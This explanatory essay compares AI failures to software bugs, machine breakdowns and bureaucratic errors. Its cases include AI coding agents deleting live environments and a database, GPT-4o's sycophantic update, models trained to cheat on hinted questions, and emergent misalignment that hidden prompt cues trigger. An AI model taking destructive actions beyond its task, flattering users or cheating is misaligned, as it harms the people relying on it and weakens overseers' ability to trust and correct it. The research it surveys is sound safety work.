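# Comparing AI failures to software bugs, machine breakdowns and bureaucratic errors

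## What a comparison says about cause, remedy and blame

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, people usually explain it by comparing it with something older: a software bug, a broken machine, an industrial accident, a bureaucracy or a disobedient employee. Engineers, sociologists, philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about which comparison fits. This matters because a company that thinks it has a bug will respond differently from one that thinks it has a disobedient employee. One example is a small interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, which two parties described in quite different terms.

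The Financial Times published the first description in February 2026, based on four sources who knew the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. In mid-December, a system that AWS customers use went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make some changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running set-up on which the service depends. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the human operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

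Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending called Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. The error was in a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that determines what its holder may do. Amazon said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand, and told the Financial Times that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. The two sides also disagree about a second incident, and an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

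These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment. The accounts could both be true, because the role could have made a deletion possible and the agent could have chosen to delete. The parties disagree about which of these to call the cause, and that choice affects what remedy seems appropriate and who gets the blame.

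When people compare an AI failure to a more familiar kind of failure, they carry over conclusions about where the cause lies, what would fix it, and who is to blame. Saying that an AI "decided" to do something treats it like an employee. If a junior engineer wipes a live system, his manager asks why he thought that was a good idea, supervises him more closely, and considers whether he or whoever left him alone with it should answer for the damage. Saying that the AI was "misconfigured" treats it like a tool. If a table saw cuts someone's thumb, the cause is how someone set up or handled the saw, the remedy is a guard on the blade, and the user, or perhaps the employer, answers for the injury. People who accept a comparison seldom argue for each of the three conclusions, which is a reason to ask about cause, remedy and blame separately for every view of AI failure.

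The AWS case is easier to assess when cause, remedy and blame are considered separately. Amazon has a point about cause. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". But a role with too many permissions explains only why a deletion was possible, not why the command was issued. A person with the same role might have tried something milder first. The AI tool's involvement would be a coincidence in the strong sense only if such tools took drastic steps no more often than people do. Amazon said that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools, but its public statement contains no rates that would let an outsider check this.

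The remedy is poor evidence for either side. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and trained its staff. The Decoder suggests that taking these measures only after the event casts doubt on the user-error explanation. That seems too quick, because a second approver would stop a rash deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agentic tools to its own customers. This gives Amazon a commercial reason to blame user error, but it does not make that explanation false.

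### Fault, error and failure

Engineers have a vocabulary for sorting out such disputes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard version. A *failure* is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

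If a recipe card lists a tablespoon of salt instead of a teaspoon, the mistake on the card is a fault, the oversalted dough is an error, and the inedible loaf is a failure. The fault is *dormant* while the card sits in a drawer and becomes *active* when somebody bakes from it. If the cook tastes the dough and throws it away, no failure occurs. The failure of one component can also act as a fault in whatever depends on it, as when a café buys the loaf for its sandwiches.

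In the AWS case, if the Financial Times's sources were right, the missing environment was the error and the 13 hours without Cost Explorer were the failure. The two accounts differ on what the fault was. Amazon's misconfigured role is what Avižienis and colleagues call a *configuration fault*, a wrong setting that can affect security, storage and the like. They also observe that a fault from outside a system usually needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the outside one do harm. On that reading, the role was the vulnerability, the delete command was the fault that exploited it, and both were needed to bring the service down.

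The word "adjudged" matters here because it makes the fault partly a matter of judgement. An earlier report by three of the same researchers, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, explains why. One can always ask a further "why" (why do programmers make mistakes, why do circuits fail?), and the report answers that "fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". Where the questioning stops depends on who is asking: a repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist will name different causes for one dead chip. Amazon stopped at the engineer's role. It could have asked why the engineer held that role, or why AWS let one person and an agent change a live system unchecked. The Financial Times's sources stopped at the agent's choice and at the engineers who left it alone. None of these stopping points is wrong as engineering, but each leads to a different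 repair.

The familiar kinds of trouble that people reach for when they explain AI differ in where the fault sits.

| Kind of trouble | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A mistake in written code or configuration that someone can in principle locate and correct | A calendar app rejects 29 February |
| Component failure | An accident that follows when a part stops meeting its specification | A worn washing-machine hose bursts and floods the kitchen |
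| System accident | An accident from an unforeseen interaction among parts, each of which may be working as specified | A fire alarm cuts the power as designed, an electric lock stays shut without power as designed, and someone cannot get out |
| Bureaucratic error | Harm from an organisation whose staff follow rules, categories or targets that do not fit the case | An office stops a man's pension because its form requires a fixed address and he lives on a boat |

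The term "system accident" belongs to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who also called such events normal accidents.

Some of these words name causes and others name effects. Avižienis and colleagues list "bug" among the words for a kind of fault and "breakdown" among the words for a kind of failure. Someone who calls an incident a bug is therefore making a claim about its cause, while someone who calls it a breakdown is only reporting that something stopped working. Quite a few arguments about AI incidents treat the two claims as the same.

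In the case of the man on the boat, the clerk followed the rule and the office delivered the service its rules described, but the result was still wrong. Under the 2004 taxonomy, if a service complies with its written specification but is unacceptable to its users, the fault is in the specification. Because people may notice such a fault only afterwards, from its consequences, the taxonomy allows that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A payroll program has a fairly complete specification, but an instruction to an AI system to sort out a problem in a cloud environment specifies very little, and reasonable people may disagree about whether it permitted deleting the environment and rebuilding it.

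### Written programs and trained models

The four kinds of trouble all come from systems whose parts people designed. Conventional software fits that description well. A programmer writes an instruction, such as one to refuse any payment that would take an account past its overdraft limit, and the computer carries it out. If the bank refuses the wrong payments, someone can trace the refusal to a line of code, change the line, and know what the change does.

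Current AI models come about differently. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a deep-learning model learns to do a task from data instead of following hand-written instructions. It consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and each connection has a strength, a number called a *weight*. At first the weights are useless. A training algorithm feeds in examples, measures how bad the output is (the *loss*), and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. In its simplest form the rule is

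new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight.

People write the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, and they choose the loss, the step size and the examples. But nobody chooses the weights themselves, which determine how the model behaves. A large model's first round of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. In later rounds developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't. As a result, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit.

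In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always putting the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody wrote the weights that produced this behavior, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. An investigator could reasonably blame the training levels, since the coin never moved in them. The remedy would then be to vary the coin's position, train again, and test whether the new agent does what the researchers wanted. This is sensible, but it gives less assurance than correcting a line of code, because nobody writes the new weights either.

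AI systems can also have ordinary bugs. A product such as a chatbot wraps one or more models in conventional software, including an interface, filters that block harmful content, connections to other programs, and settings for who may do what. People write this software and can make the usual mistakes in it. The AWS interruption seems to have involved both the conventional software and a model. The role was a written setting that someone could look up and fix in minutes, while the choice to delete and recreate, if Kiro made it, came at least partly from the model's weights.

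An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards an assigned goal, with little human intervention. Its underlying model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but extra software, which developers call scaffolding, lets it plan ahead and act on other systems. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent can delete a database before anyone has had a chance to step in. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what Bengio and colleagues call access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions (the actions it has authority to take). According to Amazon, Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and its users configure which actions it may take.

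A case from early 2026 closely resembles the AWS one, and the person involved described it himself. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, when it began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course material. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the trouble to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that it could safely delete. Grigorev recovered his data with help from AWS support. He blamed his own over-reliance on the agent rather than the laptop's set-up, whereas Amazon had blamed the role. By letting the agent do the whole job by itself, he had removed the checks that should have caught the deletion. His account also describes a kind of user error, but it identifies an earlier cause than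 a wrong setting.

### Causing, aiming and answering

These disputes are heated largely because people confuse causing an outcome, aiming at it and being answerable for it. None of the three guarantees either of the others. A loose roof tile that hits a car causes the dent without aiming at anything. A dog that pulls the roast off the table causes the loss of dinner and was trying to get the roast, but its owner apologises. An employer may have to answer for a delivery driver's crash that the employer neither wanted nor caused.

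In the AWS case, someone can accept that Kiro caused the outage and still hold the engineer, or Amazon, wholly answerable for it. Nobody has suggested that Kiro was trying to cause an outage. If the reports are right, the deletion was a means of completing the task the engineers had given it. In what sense a machine can have aims at all is a separate dispute. "User error, not AI" is a claim about both cause and blame, and a reader who accepts the claim about cause may not notice having accepted the one about blame.

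Classifying human conduct helps somewhat in deciding who is answerable for a failure. Avižienis and colleagues separate mistakes, which are unintended actions that people were unaware of, from bad decisions, which are intended actions that turned out to be wrong. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which sounds like a mistake. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", which sounds like a bad decision. Avižienis and colleagues also include incompetence, of individuals and of whole organisations, but leave it to boards of inquiry and courts to establish.

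Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, grade AI failures by human intent. A failure is *accidental* if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, *negligent* if people could have foreseen it but did not, *intentional* if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, and *malicious* if someone set out to do harm. They rate preventability separately. For example, a Chinese facial-recognition system mistook a woman's photograph on the side of a bus for the woman herself and shamed her as a jaywalker. They rate this failure as negligent but very difficult to prevent. An Amazon Alexa device recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact, which they rate as accidental but easier to prevent. Both ratings are debatable, and they concede that such judgements are partly subjective. They call the intent scale "agency", but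 it measures only the agency of people and has no separate grade for failures in which the machine itself pursued something.

On this scale, the word "foreseeable" would move the December outage from accidental to negligent, but it would not settle who was negligent. Amazon's later explanations conflict on that point. In March 2026, after further outages, the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Nolan also relays a CNBC report that an internal Amazon document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting the document was for. The deletion is equally consistent with hiding a cause and with correcting a draft, so Amazon's public statement is better evidence. Amazon attributed the one incident involving AI to a user error by an engineering team, and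 added that its own systems had let the error spread further than they should have. That puts one fault with the team and another with the company that built the systems around it.

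## The view that AI failures are software bugs

Many engineers treat a misbehaving AI product like any other faulty program. They assume that somebody made a mistake in the code or settings, that the remedy is to find and correct it, and that whoever wrote or shipped it is responsible for the damage. There are good reasons for this view. The conventional software that trains and runs AI models contains mistakes like any other software, and a few of them have caused very odd behaviour. Developers also keep old versions of their models, as they do with programs, and can restore one when a new version goes wrong.

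### Mistakes in the code

An early example comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to *fine-tune* the language model GPT-2, which means training a finished model further on a narrower task. People read four samples of the model's writing and picked the best. Training then adjusted the model towards writing that such people would rate highly, for instance cheerful continuations of a story. It did so by maximising a score of roughly this form:

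score = predicted rating − penalty weight × drift

Drift is the distance between the model's writing and what the original GPT-2 would have written. Without the penalty, a model can produce strings of words that earn high ratings but no longer read as language.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI notes that this would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. This makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole score, rating − weight × drift. That flip alone would have made training maximise −rating + weight × drift, which pushes a model away from natural language. Flipping the penalty as well gives −rating − weight × drift, so the model stayed fluent while training drove it towards the lowest ratings it could get. The raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very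 low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

A wrong sign is a very clear example of a software bug, but correcting it would not have fixed the model that run produced, because the explicit text now came from the weights. Fixing the weights meant retraining from the original GPT-2, which OpenAI considered easy because the training used so little human data.

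In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to bugs in the systems that deliver the models to users. The models' weights were not at fault, and Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality when demand is high. From 5 August, routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Separately, a wrong setting made some servers pick very unlikely words, so an English question might get an answer with Thai script in it.

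The remaining bug was harder to find. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one at random. Anthropic's servers used a fast approximate method to find the likeliest tokens, but a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. In December 2024 engineers wrote a workaround for what looked like another problem, which happened to mask this one. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler fault.

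Anthropic fixed all this with ordinary programming, without retraining any model. It corrected the routing, rolled back the bad changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The company has an obvious interest in denying that it deliberately lowered its product's quality, but it also gave the compiler's developers a short program that triggers the fault, evidence they could check themselves. Someone who had seen only the answers could easily have concluded that the model itself had deteriorated.

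Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three changes, only one of which contained a bug in the strict sense. In that change, the code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but kept clearing it on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. In another change, Anthropic chose to lower the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times, and users disliked the choice.

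The last change was a short instruction in English. Anthropic added it to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. Like a bug, the instruction could be found and deleted. But no reviewer could have spotted the mistake without testing the model, because a human programmer could follow the same instruction and program as well as before.

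### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found within days that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This tendency is known in the field as *sycophancy*. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) called it "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's account of the same title to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair to how OpenAI handled the episode, but it is less clear whether there was a bug.

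OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. In the final stage of training, the model writes responses, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

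Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user ratings 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Neither signal is broken, and the program adds them up correctly both times.

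The update passed OpenAI's tests for related reasons. It did well on the standard pre-launch evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had probably helped to cause the problem. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users instead, which it later said was a mistake.

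By Sunday 27 April the new model's flattery was plain, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback moved users off the new model but did not change that model's weights, and it withdrew anything good in the update along with the flattery. It also did not establish which change had caused the harm, which OpenAI was still investigating when it published its account. As far as anyone can tell, the older version was not free of sycophancy either. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

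OpenAI's account identifies no faulty line of code. A defender of the bug view could answer that somebody must have chosen how much each reward signal should count, and that the bug was a bad choice of those numbers. This is a reasonable reply, since a wrong setting can be a fault, but there was no correct value to compare the settings with. A programmer can see, without running the program, that a minus sign should have been a plus, but nobody can tell from the settings alone whether the weight given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is right, because the right weight is whatever produces a model that people judge acceptable.

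### What programmers can count on

Critics of the bug comparison often list assumptions that people correctly make about ordinary software but wrongly apply to trained models: that an engineer can find a mistake by studying the code, that a fixed mistake stays fixed, and that the same input always gives the same result. Some go further and deny that AI is software at all. They compare a trained model to a digital wedding photograph, which software took and stored, but which nobody would try to debug if it came out badly. A trained model is also something that software produces. It has no source code to edit in the ordinary sense, and no list of requested features to check it against.

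Programmers have replied that running a model consists of executing code. The weights are data, but nearly all software contains data. Programs can also give random outputs or be written by other programs. A model turns inputs into outputs, as a program does, while a photograph does not. These replies seem right, and they seriously weaken the photograph comparison, but they do much less to support the expectations on the list. Bugs are fixable because a person wrote down the behaviour and can change what they wrote, and a model can lack this property while being software in every technical sense.

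Engineers are less certain to locate a mistake in ordinary software than the list suggests, because large programs are also too complex to understand fully. Anthropic's bug in clearing old reasoning got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and the company took over a week to find the cause. Once its engineers found it, they could say which instruction was wrong, what it should have done, and why it produced forgetful answers. OpenAI could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in its model's failure.

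Bugs in ordinary software can also return after being fixed, as the removal of Anthropic's December workaround showed. But a corrected line of code stays the same until somebody edits it, and programmers can add a test that fails if the mistake returns. By contrast, further training can change weights throughout a model at once, including those behind a behaviour that earlier training had suppressed.

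The expectation of identical results is the weakest of these. In principle, a model will give the same output for the same input if its operators fix the source of randomness, and chat products vary their answers because developers want them to. Anthropic's compiler fault was a conventional bug, yet it came and went depending on which other operations ran nearby and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A more significant difference is that a model's behaviour can depend strongly on input features that look irrelevant to a human reader, an effect that experiments have since measured.

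A different objection comes from systems engineering, where designers of safe machines don't assume that every part works. A designer can surround a model with ordinary software that monitors it, compares it with other models, and takes over when they disagree, as some makers of self-driving systems do. This is good practice, and it would have helped in the AWS interruption, but it limits the harm a faulty model can do and doesn't fix the model. The designer also has to know how the model tends to fail, and learns this mostly by testing it.

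### Training on bad code

The strongest evidence against the idea of a local patch comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant, asked for programming help, supplied code with security holes and gave no warning. When asked about other things, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the training examples contained nothing of the kind (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

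Betley's team also trained comparison models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It also reports that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when similar insecure code came with an educational reason for wanting it, so neither training on code nor insecure code by itself seemed to be enough to cause it. Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

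Training a model on insecure code also changed its behaviour outside programming, which suggests that its coding habits are not separate from the way it treats people. A developer who corrects one behaviour by further training therefore has reason to check all the others.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested some obvious remedies. In one experiment they diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, in proportions from none to all, and asked the resulting models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They sampled 100 answers to each question and repeated the training with different random starting points. Dilution appeared to work very well. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

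The researchers then asked the same questions but added a system prompt requesting answers as Python code, a format that resembled the training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the share of misaligned answers was now 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. With 90% insecure code, it was 25.0% and 43.3%. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* because the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt contains some reminder of the bad training data.

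They produced the same pattern with recipes. They trained a version of GPT-4o on data in which fish dishes contained poison and other dishes did not, and it answered ordinary questions acceptably. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In a conventional program, this would look like a branch that somebody had written to handle text about the sea, and an auditor could find it by searching the code. Nobody wrote such a branch here, and the testers found the behavior because they had made the training data themselves and knew which cue to try.

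Retraining, the closest thing to a patch, did not fully remove the misalignment either. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Afterwards, models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained hints of code. Even the educational examples that Betley's team had found harmless affected GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

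These models were deliberately damaged, and Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They also note that the remedies often removed misalignment from answers to ordinary questions and reduced it where cues remained, so a developer is better off using them. But the experiments suggest that a clean test result should give the developer less confidence than it usually gives a programmer who has just fixed a bug.

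### Looking for the fault inside a model

Faults in a model may still have a location, and researchers have found internal patterns that go with emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, then looked for those that best pushed a normal model towards misalignment when artificially strengthened. The most effective one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on attempts to trick a chatbot into playing a different character. The researchers concluded that it represents a kind of simulated character and named it the "toxic persona".

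This is more useful than treating a model as a set of numbers that can't be explained. It also offers an explanation of why training on insecure code changes so much of a model's other behavior: the training strengthens a character who would write such code, along with that character's other habits. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions or context that the training data imply, while others attribute it to properties of the training process. The question remains open.

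If a pattern causes the trouble, engineers might counteract it directly while the model runs, without retraining. *Activation Steering* tried something close to this on its financially corrupted model. It pushed the model's internal activity along a direction that corresponded to honesty in the healthy model, using two versions of the method. On a test of honesty, the corrupted model's score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with one version and 74.6% with the other, well above the healthy model's 56.3%. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively, so over half of them remained. Pushing against misalignment itself, instead of towards honesty, might reduce them further.

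Most developers would rather train a bad behaviour out. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this on models first trained to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Many of the training questions came with a false hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT favoured a certain wrong option, and the models learned to follow it. The researchers measured cheating as the share of questions that a model got right without the hint but changed to the hinted wrong answer with it.

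They compared four main approaches. *Supervised fine-tuning* shows the model good answers to imitate. *Gradient ascent* reverses the usual training on the cheating examples, to make cheating answers less likely. *Reinforcement learning* lets the model try its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Their own method, PEARL, is a kind of reinforcement learning that gives the model practice at recovering. The researchers collect answers from the cheating model, cut them off at random points, and make the model under repair continue from there. Each continuation earns +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one, and the training compares it with other continuations from the same starting point:

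advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group spread

Comparing within groups keeps the easy starting points, which the model already handles well, from outweighing the hard ones. The results for Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models, varied widely.

| Qwen3-4B | Cheating rate | Correct without a hint | Correct with a false hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8% | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| After training to cheat | 71.9% | 46.8% | 9.7% |
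| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 74.8% | 25.1% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 1.6% | 49.7% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent has the lowest cheating rate here, but it left the model getting almost none of the hinted questions right. A developer who checked only the cheating rate would have thought the problem was solved. Reinforcement learning alone made the cheating model worse in every column. But when the researchers used it on the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, which they had also taught to cheat, cheating fell from 70.3% to 6.6%. Accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.1% without a hint and from 14.0% to 50.8% with a false one. A programmer would be surprised if a patch fixed one program and broke a similar, smaller one.

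On the other hand, supervised fine-tuning and PEARL both worked, leaving Qwen3-4B less easily misled by false hints than before it was taught to cheat. This is evidence that developers can remove a bad behaviour from a model, at least when they know exactly what triggers it and can write examples against it.

He and colleagues also tested whether the repairs last after further training, either on the original bad data or on unrelated reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning often suppressed the behaviour only shallowly, so it was easy to bring back. PEARL held up best in most settings, but on Qwen3-4B, which had a clear trigger, supervised fine-tuning held up better against a large amount of the bad data. The durability of a repair therefore has to be measured for each model and method.

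### "Software never fails"

Some safety engineers object to the talk of software failures from the opposite direction. The Entropic Thoughts blog essay *Software Never Fails* sets out their reasoning. A component fails when it has been doing what its designers intended and something makes it stop, such as a fan blade snapping or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a memory chip. Software doesn't fail this way because it is pure design. It doesn't wear out, and it does exactly what its instructions specify. If the result is terrible, the instructions were terrible from the start. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra disliked the word "bug" for a similar reason.

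This uses "failure" more narrowly than Avižienis and colleagues do, since by their definition software can fail without anything breaking. But the narrower usage is useful in practice. A company can guard against a worn-out power supply by installing a second one. If its database software fills the disk with useless records under certain conditions, a second copy will probably do the same, so the engineers would do better to find out what those conditions are.

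Entropic Thoughts applies the claim to ten well-known cases, including the overdoses delivered by the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in the 1980s. The essay's author had asked a language model for ten software disasters, but it listed one twice, so the author included the model itself in place of the duplicate. The essay argues that the model's mistake was not a random failure either, because unreliability is part of how such models work.

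Half of the claim applies to AI models. Weights, like code, don't wear out. The April version of GPT-4o was sycophantic from the moment OpenAI released it, so it made sense to look for the conditions under which it flattered people, and the reasons the tests had missed them, rather than for a moment when it broke.

The other half, that software does what people told it to do, fits some AI failures much better than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly says that misaligned systems "work exactly as programmed" but pursue goals that people did not want. This describes GPT-2 with the flipped sign quite well, since the training code did exactly what was written. It is much less helpful for the models that praised Nazis after training on insecure code. Both the program that adjusted their weights and the program that ran them worked, but neither contained an instruction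 about Nazis. Entropic Thoughts would presumably call the behaviour an "emergent feature", its term for something that nobody requested and that arises from the interaction of parts. For a conventional program, the term gives an investigator something to study, namely how the written parts interact. For a model, it adds little beyond the fact that the behaviour was in the weights.

Calling AI failures software bugs also implies that people are responsible for them. This is more defensible than the explanation of what causes the failures. Nobody at OpenAI programmed the model to flatter users, but people there chose the reward signals, decided what to test, and released the model despite their expert testers' doubts. OpenAI accepted that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

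## The view that AI failures are breakdowns and accidents in complex systems

Engineers had theories of failure long before there were programs to debug. In the simplest cases a part wears out. Nobody can say when a particular light bulb will go, but a manufacturer who burns a thousand of them can say roughly how many will go in a year. A factory can then decide how often to replace its bulbs and how many spares to keep. Engineers also use *redundancy*, which means installing a second part that takes over when the first one stops. If a pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and a second pump fails independently of it, the chance of losing both that year is

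1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The multiplication only works if the failures are independent. Two pumps on the same power cable will both stop when somebody digs through it.

The chips that run an AI model wear out, but its weights do not, because answering a question leaves them unchanged. A second copy of the model would tend to give the same bad answers.

The closest thing to mechanical wear in an AI model is a change in the world around it. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent card payments, and thieves then change their methods. The model catches less and less fraud, as a clogged filter catches less dirt. A new filter would help, but a new copy of the model would do no better than the old one, so the bank has to retrain the model on newer payments. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, call this kind of weakness *incompleteness*,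 meaning that a model learns from a subset of the world and may do badly on data unlike what it learned from.

Systems that keep learning while in use can deteriorate more literally. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes *bursting*, a problem in adaptive control systems in the 1970s and 1980s. These controllers continually re-estimate how the machine they run behaves. During long calm periods, the data varied too little to keep the estimates accurate, and they drifted until the machine suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing data, so the estimates recovered and the machine ran smoothly again. Operators who didn't know about the effect couldn't make sense of it.

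### From a faulty switch to an unsafe design

People often suspect a broken part first and only later find that the cause is elsewhere. The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

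The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment into a target, and a filter behind the target absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it hit the patient directly. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical *interlocks*, devices that physically stop the beam from starting in an unsafe state. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left much of that job to software.

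In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that programs don't wear out and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or random disturbances such as stray particles. It left out programming mistakes that testing had missed. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. The assumption about wear is true, but AECL wrongly concluded from it that the computer could fail only by breaking.

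In July 1985 a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped and indicated that it had delivered no dose. Each time, the operator pressed a key to continue, as was normal practice. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical treatment is about 200. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected one of the small switches that indicated the turntable's position. It redesigned the arrangement so that the computer could tolerate any one switch failing, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange burn that winter, the hospital's staff doubted that the machine was responsible, partly because of that figure.

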